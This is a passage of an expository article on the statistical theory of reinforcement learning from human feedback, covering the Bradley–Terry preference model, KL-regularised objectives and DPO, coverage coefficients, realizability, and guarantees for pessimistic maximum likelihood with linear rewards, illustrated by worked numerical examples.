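# Coverage and Function-Class Assumptions in the Theory of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

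## What do "coverage" and "function class" mean in learning from preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer from each. The method fits a numerical score, called the reward, to these choices, then trains the system to produce outputs that score well. Developers of language models use RLHF because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to specify in advance.

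The statistical theory of RLHF concerns when a system trained on a finite number of human comparisons is good by the standard of the people who made them. Its results depend on assumptions about coverage and the function class. Coverage is how well the comparisons represent the outputs that a given system would produce. A function class is the set of candidates, either reward functions or whole systems, from which the learner chooses. Offline reinforcement learning, the wider study of learning to act from a fixed data set, also relies on these two kinds of assumption. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) surveys that field.

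### From comparisons to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline for language models. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers to produce the reference policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The developers then sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, ask labellers which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy.

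Each record in the preference data holds a prompt, two responses and the labeller's choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such records. The prompt was a question about who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The labeller preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The record does not include how much better that answer was, or why.

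A language model writes its response one token, or small piece of text, at a time, but most of the theory treats the whole response as a single action taken after seeing the prompt. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defends this simplification on the grounds that the state is just the text so far, so the only randomness between tokens comes from the model's own choices. But when a trajectory has many steps and the environment is uncertain, it matters whether the data must cover whole trajectories or only single steps. Treating each response as one action also makes the set of actions enormous. Meta's language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 16 billion possible responses of just two tokens. Any data set will therefore contain at most a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

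### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, the theory needs an assumption about how labellers choose. Nearly all of it uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends on the difference between their true rewards $r^*$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

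Here $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older theory of consumer and perceptual choice. Suppose a labeller perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the labeller's choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

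Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0. A labeller prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, A to D with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, and B to C with probability $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. The model rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats all disagreement as noise around one shared reward, but Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that real labels also reflect fatigue, expertise and differences in values.

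The learner does not know $r^*$. It picks from its class of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ the one under which the observed choices are most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. This is logistic regression, with reward differences in place of the usual predictors.

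The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons can reveal only those differences. Adding 10 to the reward of every response in the example gives 12, 11, 11 and 10 and leaves every preference probability unchanged. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt, since labellers never compare responses to different prompts. Comparisons therefore identify the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt.

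This does not affect the choice of policy, because adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. But a reward model's raw score has no absolute meaning, and a theorem about recovering "the" reward needs a convention for selecting one reward function. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response. Another common convention sets the average reward for each prompt to zero.

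Another reason large reward differences are hard to measure is that the worse response rarely wins. It wins about once in 150 comparisons at a difference of 5, and about once in 22,000 at a difference of 10. Past some point, increasing the difference barely changes the labels, which is why analyses usually assume that rewards lie in a bounded range.

### What the policy is for, and how to train it

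The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected true reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r^*(x,y)]$, where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The suboptimality of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the gap

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy it competes with. That policy is often the best one possible, but it need not be. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, let it be any policy of interest, a freedom that matters when the best policy produces responses the data never show.

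Developers rarely maximise the estimated reward alone, because $\hat r$ can be badly wrong about unusual responses. They maximise the KL-regularised objective instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi$ equals the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as $\pi$ moves away from it. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

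This problem has an exact solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, and working out the derivative shows that $r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ must take the same value for every response to the prompt. Rearranging gives

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

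where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential in the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001. With the true rewards and $\beta = 1$, the solution gives A with probability 0.73; with $\beta = 0.25$, the figure is 0.98. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

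Rafailov and colleagues read the same equation backwards. If a policy solves the problem for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, which recovers their reward difference of 1. Since the prompt-only term cancels from every comparison, the learner can put the log-ratio straight into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fit the policy itself. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), and its loss is

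$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

DPO maximizes the likelihood from the previous section, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. It needs no separate reward model and samples no new responses during training.

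Papers differ on which quantity the final policy should maximise. Huang and colleagues use the KL term in their algorithm but judge the resulting policy by expected reward alone. Song and colleagues include the KL term when judging the policy, as does *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), a paper on collecting comparisons during training. Bounds on "suboptimality" from two papers may therefore limit different quantities.

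### Coverage

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a response drawn for the preference data is $y$. Often $\mu$ is the reference policy, though the responses may also come from other models. The commonest measure of how well $\mu$ covers a policy is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^\pi = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

This is a concentrability coefficient, and smaller is better. A value of 5 means that no response is more than five times as likely under the policy as in the data. The coefficient matters because a reward estimate's average squared error over responses drawn from the policy $\pi$ is at most $C^\pi$ times its average squared error over responses drawn from the data distribution $\mu$. If the error on the data is 0.01, the error under the policy is at most 0.02 when the coefficient is 2. When the coefficient is 1,000, the bound is 10, which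 is useless for rewards between 0 and 2.

The coefficients for the four responses, with $\mu$ equal to the reference policy above and 1,000 comparisons of two responses each, are as follows.

| Response | True reward | Share of the data, μ | Expected appearances | Coefficient of the policy that always gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 600 | 3.3 |
| C | 1 | 0.199 | 398 | 5.0 |
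| D | 0 | 0.001 | 2 | 1,000 |

The data cover the best response well and the worst one, D, hardly at all. Coverage of D matters even though a good policy would never give it, because the learner has to infer from the data that D is bad. In about 14 out of 100 such data sets, D does not appear, and the likelihood is the same whatever reward D has. In about 6 out of 100, D appears and wins every comparison it is in. If the class allows each response its own reward, the maximum likelihood estimate then places D as far above the others as the permitted range allows. A policy that maximises $\hat r$ will always answer D, at a suboptimality of 2, the worst possible.

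*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) constructs the same trap for a learner that sees rewards directly. The best option always gives a reward of 1/2. A worse option gives a reward of 1 only a quarter of the time, but it looks better because it was tried once and happened to give 1. Learners that fall into the trap need a different kind of coverage from those that avoid it.

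Global coverage means that $C^\pi$ is small for every policy in the class. In the table, the largest $C^\pi$ is 1,000, because the class includes the policy that always answers D. Single-policy coverage requires only that $C^{\pi^*}$ be small for the comparison policy $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ always answers A, then $C^{\pi^*}$ is 2. Single-policy coverage is one form of partial coverage, which is any condition weaker than global coverage. It can be enough if the learner discounts estimates that rest on little data, usually through pessimism, which means judging each policy by its worst-case value over the rewards consistent with the data.

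Global coverage over all conceivable policies is a very demanding condition for text. Some response must have a probability no greater than one divided by the number of responses, so the coefficient is at least the number of responses, which is 16 billion for the two-token responses mentioned earlier. Restricting the class of policies can lower the coefficient. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines the coefficient relative to a policy class, taking the maximum only over policies in that class.

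Coverage can also be measured by an average ratio instead of the largest one. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over the responses the policy gives, which puts less weight on a high ratio for a rare response. A policy that answers A 99% of the time and D 1% of the time has a largest ratio of 10, which comes from D, but an average ratio of only about 2.1. Two theorems that both assume "good coverage" may bound different ratios, so it is worth checking which one each uses.

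### Function classes, realizability and sample complexity

In the trap above, each response had its own reward, so learning about A, B or C revealed nothing about D. A narrower function class can make up for this missing coverage. Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions: the true one, which gives A, B, C and D rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and its reverse, which gives them 0, 1, 1 and 2. Comparisons of A with B can then tell them apart, because labellers pick A 73% of the time under the true function and 27% under its reverse. A few dozen such comparisons would usually be enough, even if D never appeared in the data.

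That works only if the class contains the true reward function. If D's true reward were 3, the learner would still choose the first candidate, because it fits the many comparisons among A, B and C. The learner would keep answering A, whose reward is one unit below that of the best response, however many comparisons it collected. The realizability assumption rules this out by requiring that the class contain the true reward function, or at least one that differs from it only by a function of the prompt.

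In real systems, the class is the set of functions that a neural network with a fixed design can compute as its weights vary. For a reward model, the network is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. With DPO the learner chooses among policies, so realizability means that the policy class contains the solution of the regularised problem for the true reward. Huang and colleagues note that, in their closely related setting, this is equivalent to realizability of the reward, because the formula linking rewards and policies converts a class of either into a class of the other.

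A larger class is more likely to contain the truth, but it also contains more candidates that fit the data by luck. Jiang and Xie illustrate this problem with ordinary classification, where $n$ labelled examples are used to estimate a classifier's error rate. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the estimate is off by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 4.3 percentage points. Making the guarantee hold for every member of a finite class at once requires dividing $\delta$ by the size of the class, which raises the margin to 7.3 points for a thousand classifiers and 9.4 for a million. The margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so theorists can work with large classes. For infinite classes, they use other measures of size.

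Such bounds depend more strongly on coverage. When a learner sees rewards directly and estimates the value of one policy by reweighting data from another, Jiang and Xie bound the error in the one-step case by a constant times $\sqrt{C\log(1/\delta)/n}$, for rewards between 0 and 1 and density ratios of at most $C$. Solving for $n$ gives the sample complexity, the number of samples sufficient to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is proportional to $C\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this number, and raising the coverage coefficient $C$ from 2 to 1,000 multiplies it by 500.

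With preference data, the learner sees only choices, and it must find a good policy as well as evaluate one. The theorems differ in the coverage they assume, the function class they allow and the algorithm they analyse, but each bounds the suboptimality in terms of the number of comparisons $n$, the coverage and the function class.

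## What can be guaranteed when the reward is linear?

Theorists understand RLHF best when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. The central results come from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They prove that maximum likelihood estimates the weights accurately wherever the comparisons are informative. A policy that maximises the estimated reward can still be bad, however many comparisons are used to estimate it, but a pessimistic policy does well if the data cover one good policy.

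### The linear model

The features of prompt $x$ and response $y$ form a vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ numbers, and the reward is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

The feature map $\phi$ is known in advance, so the learner only has to find the weights $\theta$. In a language model, $\phi(x,y)$ is usually the output of the last hidden layer, so learning $\theta$ amounts to training one new final layer. In practice, the features can also change during training. When OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early language model fine-tuned with RLHF, it did not hold the rest of the network fixed.

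The theorems assume that each feature vector has length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, so every reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$. They also require the weights to sum to zero, a convention that makes the solution unique when each response has its own weight.

For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^{*\top} z_i)$, where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights. The comparisons therefore carry information about $\theta^*$ only along the directions of the vectors $z_i$. The covariance matrix of feature differences records how much information there is in each direction:

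$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \|u\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}.$$

To interpret the norm on the right, let $u$ be the error in the estimated weights. Then $u^\top \Sigma u$ is the average of $(u^\top z_i)^2$, which is the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences over the pairs that labellers compared.

### How accurate is the estimated reward?

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

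$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant. The small number $\lambda > 0$ makes the matrix invertible even when the data miss some direction entirely, and a suitable choice of $\lambda$ keeps the bound of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2 n)}$. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows with the square root of the number of features.

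The proof weighs the curvature of the loss against the noise in its gradient. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, and its matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2 \ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\, z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \sigma'(t) = \frac{1}{2+e^{t}+e^{-t}}.$$

The slope $\sigma'$ of the logistic function falls as $t$ moves away from zero. Since $\theta^\top z_i$ lies between $-2LB$ and $2LB$, the slope is never below $\gamma$, and the second derivative of the loss is at least $\gamma\Sigma$. The loss is therefore strongly convex in covered directions, which means it rises at least quadratically as the weights move along them from the minimizer. The loss is flat along any direction orthogonal to every $z_i$.

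The gradient of the loss at the true weights is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i z_i$, where $V_i$ is the label (1 if the first response won, 0 if not) minus the probability that the first response wins. The $V_i$ are independent, have mean zero and never exceed 1 in absolute value. The expected squared length of the gradient, measured in the norm of $\Sigma^{-1}$, is at most $d/n$, because each of the $d$ directions contributes at most $1/n$. A concentration inequality then bounds the squared length by a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ with probability $1-\delta$.

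The estimate $\hat\theta$ has a loss no higher than that of $\theta^*$, so the curvature cannot cost it more than the noisy gradient gains it. Writing $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^*$ and leaving out $\lambda$, this gives

$$\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla \ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma .$$

Dividing both sides by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ produces the bound.

The argument extends one in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which gave every item its own quality score. Researchers still rely on the linear version. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies it twice to the same pairs of responses, once for each of two reward functions.

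### A greedy policy that never improves

A small error in this norm does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt, four actions (responses) and true weights $\theta^* = (-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between actions 1 and 2, and one is between actions 2 and 3. The last column of the table gives the estimates for $n = 10{,}000$ and $B = 2$ when action 2 beats action 3.

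| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in | Estimated reward if action 2 beats action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Action 4 has the highest reward. Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of the second weight but no information about the first. The learner can estimate the first weight only from the single comparison of actions 2 and 3. Action 3's reward is higher by 1, so action 2 wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or about 27%.

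When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit $B$ allows, about 1.36, although the true value is −1. The greedy policy, which maximises the estimated reward, then chooses action 1, whose true reward is −0.9. The best available reward is 0.1, so the policy loses 1. If chance also makes the estimated second weight negative, the policy chooses action 2 and loses 1.1. Raising $n$ does not help, because the data still contain only one comparison of actions 2 and 3. For large $n$, the expected loss stays at 0.27 or more. The published theorem gives a weaker lower bound of 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

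This is compatible with the error bound. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the $n$ comparisons depends on it, so the error contributes $2.36/\sqrt{n}$ to the norm, or 0.024 at $n = 10{,}000$. The estimated reward is accurate on average over the comparisons in the data, but a greedy policy can choose the action whose reward is most overestimated, even if the error barely affects that average.

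### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

To avoid this, the pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues starts from the same estimate $\hat\theta$ and builds a confidence set, which contains every permitted weight vector within a distance $f$ of it:

$$\Theta(\hat\theta) = \big\{\theta : \|\theta\|\le B,\ \ \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le f\big\},$$

where $f$ is the right-hand side of the error bound. The distance condition describes an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions the comparisons cover well and long in those they cover badly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the set.

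The algorithm then scores each policy by its worst-case value over the set. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and let $v$ be a fixed reference vector, which for the moment can be zero. The worst-case value is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta(\hat\theta)} \theta^\top\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big) = \hat\theta^\top\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big) - f\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

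The first term on the right is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty that is large when the policy's features point in a direction the data cover poorly. The closed form is exact when the ellipsoid is the only constraint. Adding the constraint $\|\theta\|\le B$ can raise the worst-case value but not lower it. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

In the four-action example with $v = 0$, let $f = 5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.05 at $n = 10{,}000$. If only one of the $n$ comparisons covers a direction, the penalty for that direction is $f\sqrt{n} = 5$ at any sample size. This penalty lowers the worst-case values of actions 1 and 2 to −3.54 and −3.64. Action 4 depends only on the second weight, so its penalty and worst-case value are both 0.05. Action 3 has no features, so its value is zero. The pessimistic policy therefore picks action 4, even though the data still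 include the misleading comparison. With fewer comparisons or a larger $f$, it might choose action 3 instead, at a loss of only 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example, with $n$ from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. The estimation error in the covariance norm fell as $n$ grew, but the greedy policy still did not perform well. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality shrank towards zero.

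### The guarantee and its form of coverage

For any reference vector $v$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $J'(\pi)$ be the true value measured from the same reference point, $J(\pi)-\theta^{*\top}v$. Then

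$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J'(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J'(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The third is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, because $\hat J$ is then a lower bound on the true value. The first bracket is the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the value of $\pi^*$. Both $\theta^*$ and the worst-case weights lie within $f$ of $\hat\theta$, so this amount is at most $2f$ times the final factor in the theorem.

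For a greedy policy the third bracket does not vanish. It measures how much the learner overestimates the policy it chose, and since nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, controlling this error requires global coverage. Jiang and Xie make the same point about offline learning in general, that a learner that maximises a lower confidence bound can fall short of the policy it competes with only by underestimating that policy. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learner competes with every policy that the data cover.

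The final factor in the theorem is the feature version of single-policy coverage. If a fraction $p$ of the comparisons have a feature difference equal to $\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v$ and the rest have differences orthogonal to it, the factor is about $1/\sqrt{p}$. Its square therefore corresponds to the largest probability ratio, $C^\pi$, in the setting where each response has its own reward.

The two measures can give opposite results. Action 4 never appears in the data, so a policy that always chooses it has an infinite probability ratio. But its feature coverage is nearly perfect, because comparisons of actions 1 and 2 test the one weight that determines its reward. With $v = 0$, its feature factor is $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, almost exactly 1. (The paper prints this number without the square root.) Action 1, by contrast, makes up about half the responses in the data, so its probability ratio is about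 2, but its feature factor is about $\sqrt{n}$, or 100 when $n$ is 10,000. With a linear reward, the learner can judge responses it has never seen, but it may be unable to judge responses it has seen thousands of times if labellers never compared them with the right alternatives.

Global coverage can also be stated in terms of features, as the requirement that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ be well above zero, so that the comparisons provide information about every direction. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* gives a simpler but weaker bound under this condition, replacing the coverage of a particular policy with the coverage of the worst-covered direction.

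When every response has its own weight, $\Sigma$ is the Laplacian matrix of a graph that links each pair of responses that labellers compared. Shah and colleagues showed that the best achievable accuracy depends on the shape of this graph. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the reward difference between responses A and B. If labellers only compare A with B, the coverage factor is 1. If half the comparisons are between A and C and the other half are between C and B, the factor is 2, and the learner needs four times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

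### Choosing the reference vector

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so it makes sense to measure a policy's value relative to a baseline. Subtracting $v$ from the features does this by making $\hat J(\pi)$ the policy's worst-case gain over a response with features $v$. Zhu and colleagues show why this is needed using two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so its weight doesn't affect which action is better, and comparing them gives no information about it. With $v = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, uncertainty about this weight makes the coverage factor of the first action about 100, and the factor grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v = (1,0)$, the factor is about 1.

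As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. This fails in their own four-action example, where action 2 is the most frequent. The table gives the worst-case gains over each baseline, again after the misleading comparison and with $f = 0.05$.

| Action | True reward | Worst-case gain over action 3 (v = 0) | Worst-case gain over action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
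| 1 | −0.9 | −3.54 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −3.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −6.36 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −6.26 |

Relative to action 2, action 1 is a small but certain improvement, while the value of action 4 depends on the weight that only one comparison tests. The pessimistic policy picks action 1 and loses 1. It would pick action 1 even if that comparison had come out the right way, because the penalty of 5 would still exceed the estimated gain from action 4. The theorem still holds, but the coverage factor for action 4 is now about $\sqrt{n}$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the error bound, so the guarantee does not improve as $n$ grows. Pessimism keeps a learner close to its baseline, so the learner can be relied on to find a good policy only if well-covered comparisons connect the baseline to one.

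### Can any method do better?

No method can improve much on how this guarantee depends on $n$, $d$ and coverage. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the coverage factor (with $v=0$ and $\lambda=0$) is at most some number $\Lambda \ge 2$. They prove that for a suitable feature map with $d > 6$, and for $n$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, every learner faces some problem on which

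$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; C\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

The proof uses $d/3$ separate prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, the first response is either better or worse than the second by a small gap $\Delta$, and learning about one prompt doesn't help with another. The third response has zero reward and serves as the baseline. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve the first response, or about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ per prompt. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons, so the learner cannot detect gaps below roughly $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ and must guess which of the first two responses is better.

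The construction uses a weight vector with norm at most 1. It therefore does not show whether the factor $1/\gamma$ in the upper bound is necessary, and the two bounds match only when the reward range is fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a newer lower bound in terms of coverage and dimension. This bound applies to every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting policy, including DPO.

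Labellers often rank several responses at once, and Zhu and colleagues extend the upper bounds to rankings of $K$ responses. They assume the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller repeatedly picks the best remaining response, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r^*}$. One estimator maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other splits each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both support a pessimistic policy with a guarantee of the same form. The proven bound for the whole-ranking estimator is worse by a factor of $K^2$. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose analysis, because that estimator has the smaller variance with enough data.

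### The cost of a wide reward range

The constant $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward difference. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of zero, about 0.105 at 2 and about 0.000045 at 10. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so raising the largest difference from 2 to 10 multiplies that number by about 5.3 million.

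The lemma as printed has $LB$ as the exponent in $\gamma$, but the proof requires $2LB$ because the rewards of two responses can lie at opposite ends of the range. With $LB = 5$, the correction lowers $\gamma$ from 0.0066 to 0.000045. When labellers compare whole trajectories of $H$ steps, the rewards add up and the exponent becomes $2HLB$.

Part of this exponential factor reflects a real difficulty, because the labels barely change once the difference in reward is large. But the proof assigns the lowest possible slope to every comparison, including close ones, which are far more informative. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) derives a confidence ellipsoid for the same estimator whose radius grows with $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ instead of $1/\gamma$. When the largest difference is 10, the factor is about 150 instead of 22,000. Some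 algorithms that collect new comparisons avoid the exponential factor entirely.

Even with a narrow range, the bound is too loose for planning how much data to collect. For a reward model with 4,096 features and a largest reward difference of 2, if the unspecified constant $C$ is 1, the bound guarantees a typical error of 0.1 in reward differences only with about 37 million comparisons. The bound is useful for showing how the error scales with each quantity.

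### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee for pessimism depends on labellers choosing at random in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) gives an example in which they do not. Labellers always prefer action 3 to action 2 and action 2 to action 1. The data contain many comparisons of actions 1 and 2, at least one of actions 2 and 3, and none of actions 1 and 3. Since action 2 always beats action 1, widening the gap between their estimated rewards keeps raising the likelihood, and only the limit on the length of the weight vector stops the gap from growing. If comparisons of actions 1 and 2 are more than about 40 times as common as comparisons of actions 2 and 3, the estimate separates actions 1 and 2 so much that, within this limit, it ranks action 2 above action 3. Pessimism then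 lowers action 3 further relative to action 2, because action 3 has less data and receives a larger penalty. A learner that only required its rewards to agree with every recorded choice would rank the actions correctly.

Bounding the rewards also matters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) study a three-action version of their counterexample in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, in which one action wins its only comparison by luck. Without a bound, the maximum likelihood estimate of that action's reward is infinite, and no finite penalty can offset it. In simulations with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 actions, pessimistic maximum likelihood still selected poor actions when they optimized the policy strongly for estimated reward. They suggest that the unbounded rewards may be the reason, though they used only one random seed.

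The same paper points out that a neural network's rewards may be unbounded, and that finding its confidence set is difficult and takes a lot of computation. It proposes a substitute that gradually replaces each recorded choice with the model's own predicted probability, so that rarely compared responses stay near their initial reward. The experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its choices. Policies trained against ordinary reward models began to get worse, as measured by the true reward, within a few thousand steps, while those trained with the substitute kept improving.

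The KL penalty is a cruder form of caution that keeps the policy near responses the data are likely to cover. Zhu and colleagues regard their analysis as a theoretical reason for such penalties, but in their theorem they evaluate policies by reward alone. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the linear analysis to the KL-regularised objective and find that pessimism still works. They also show how to build pessimism into DPO and into PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the linear error bound to relate its penalty, designed for neural reward models, to optimising the worst case over a confidence set. The argument also treats the neural reward model as linear.

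## Why do so many analyses assume a linear reward?

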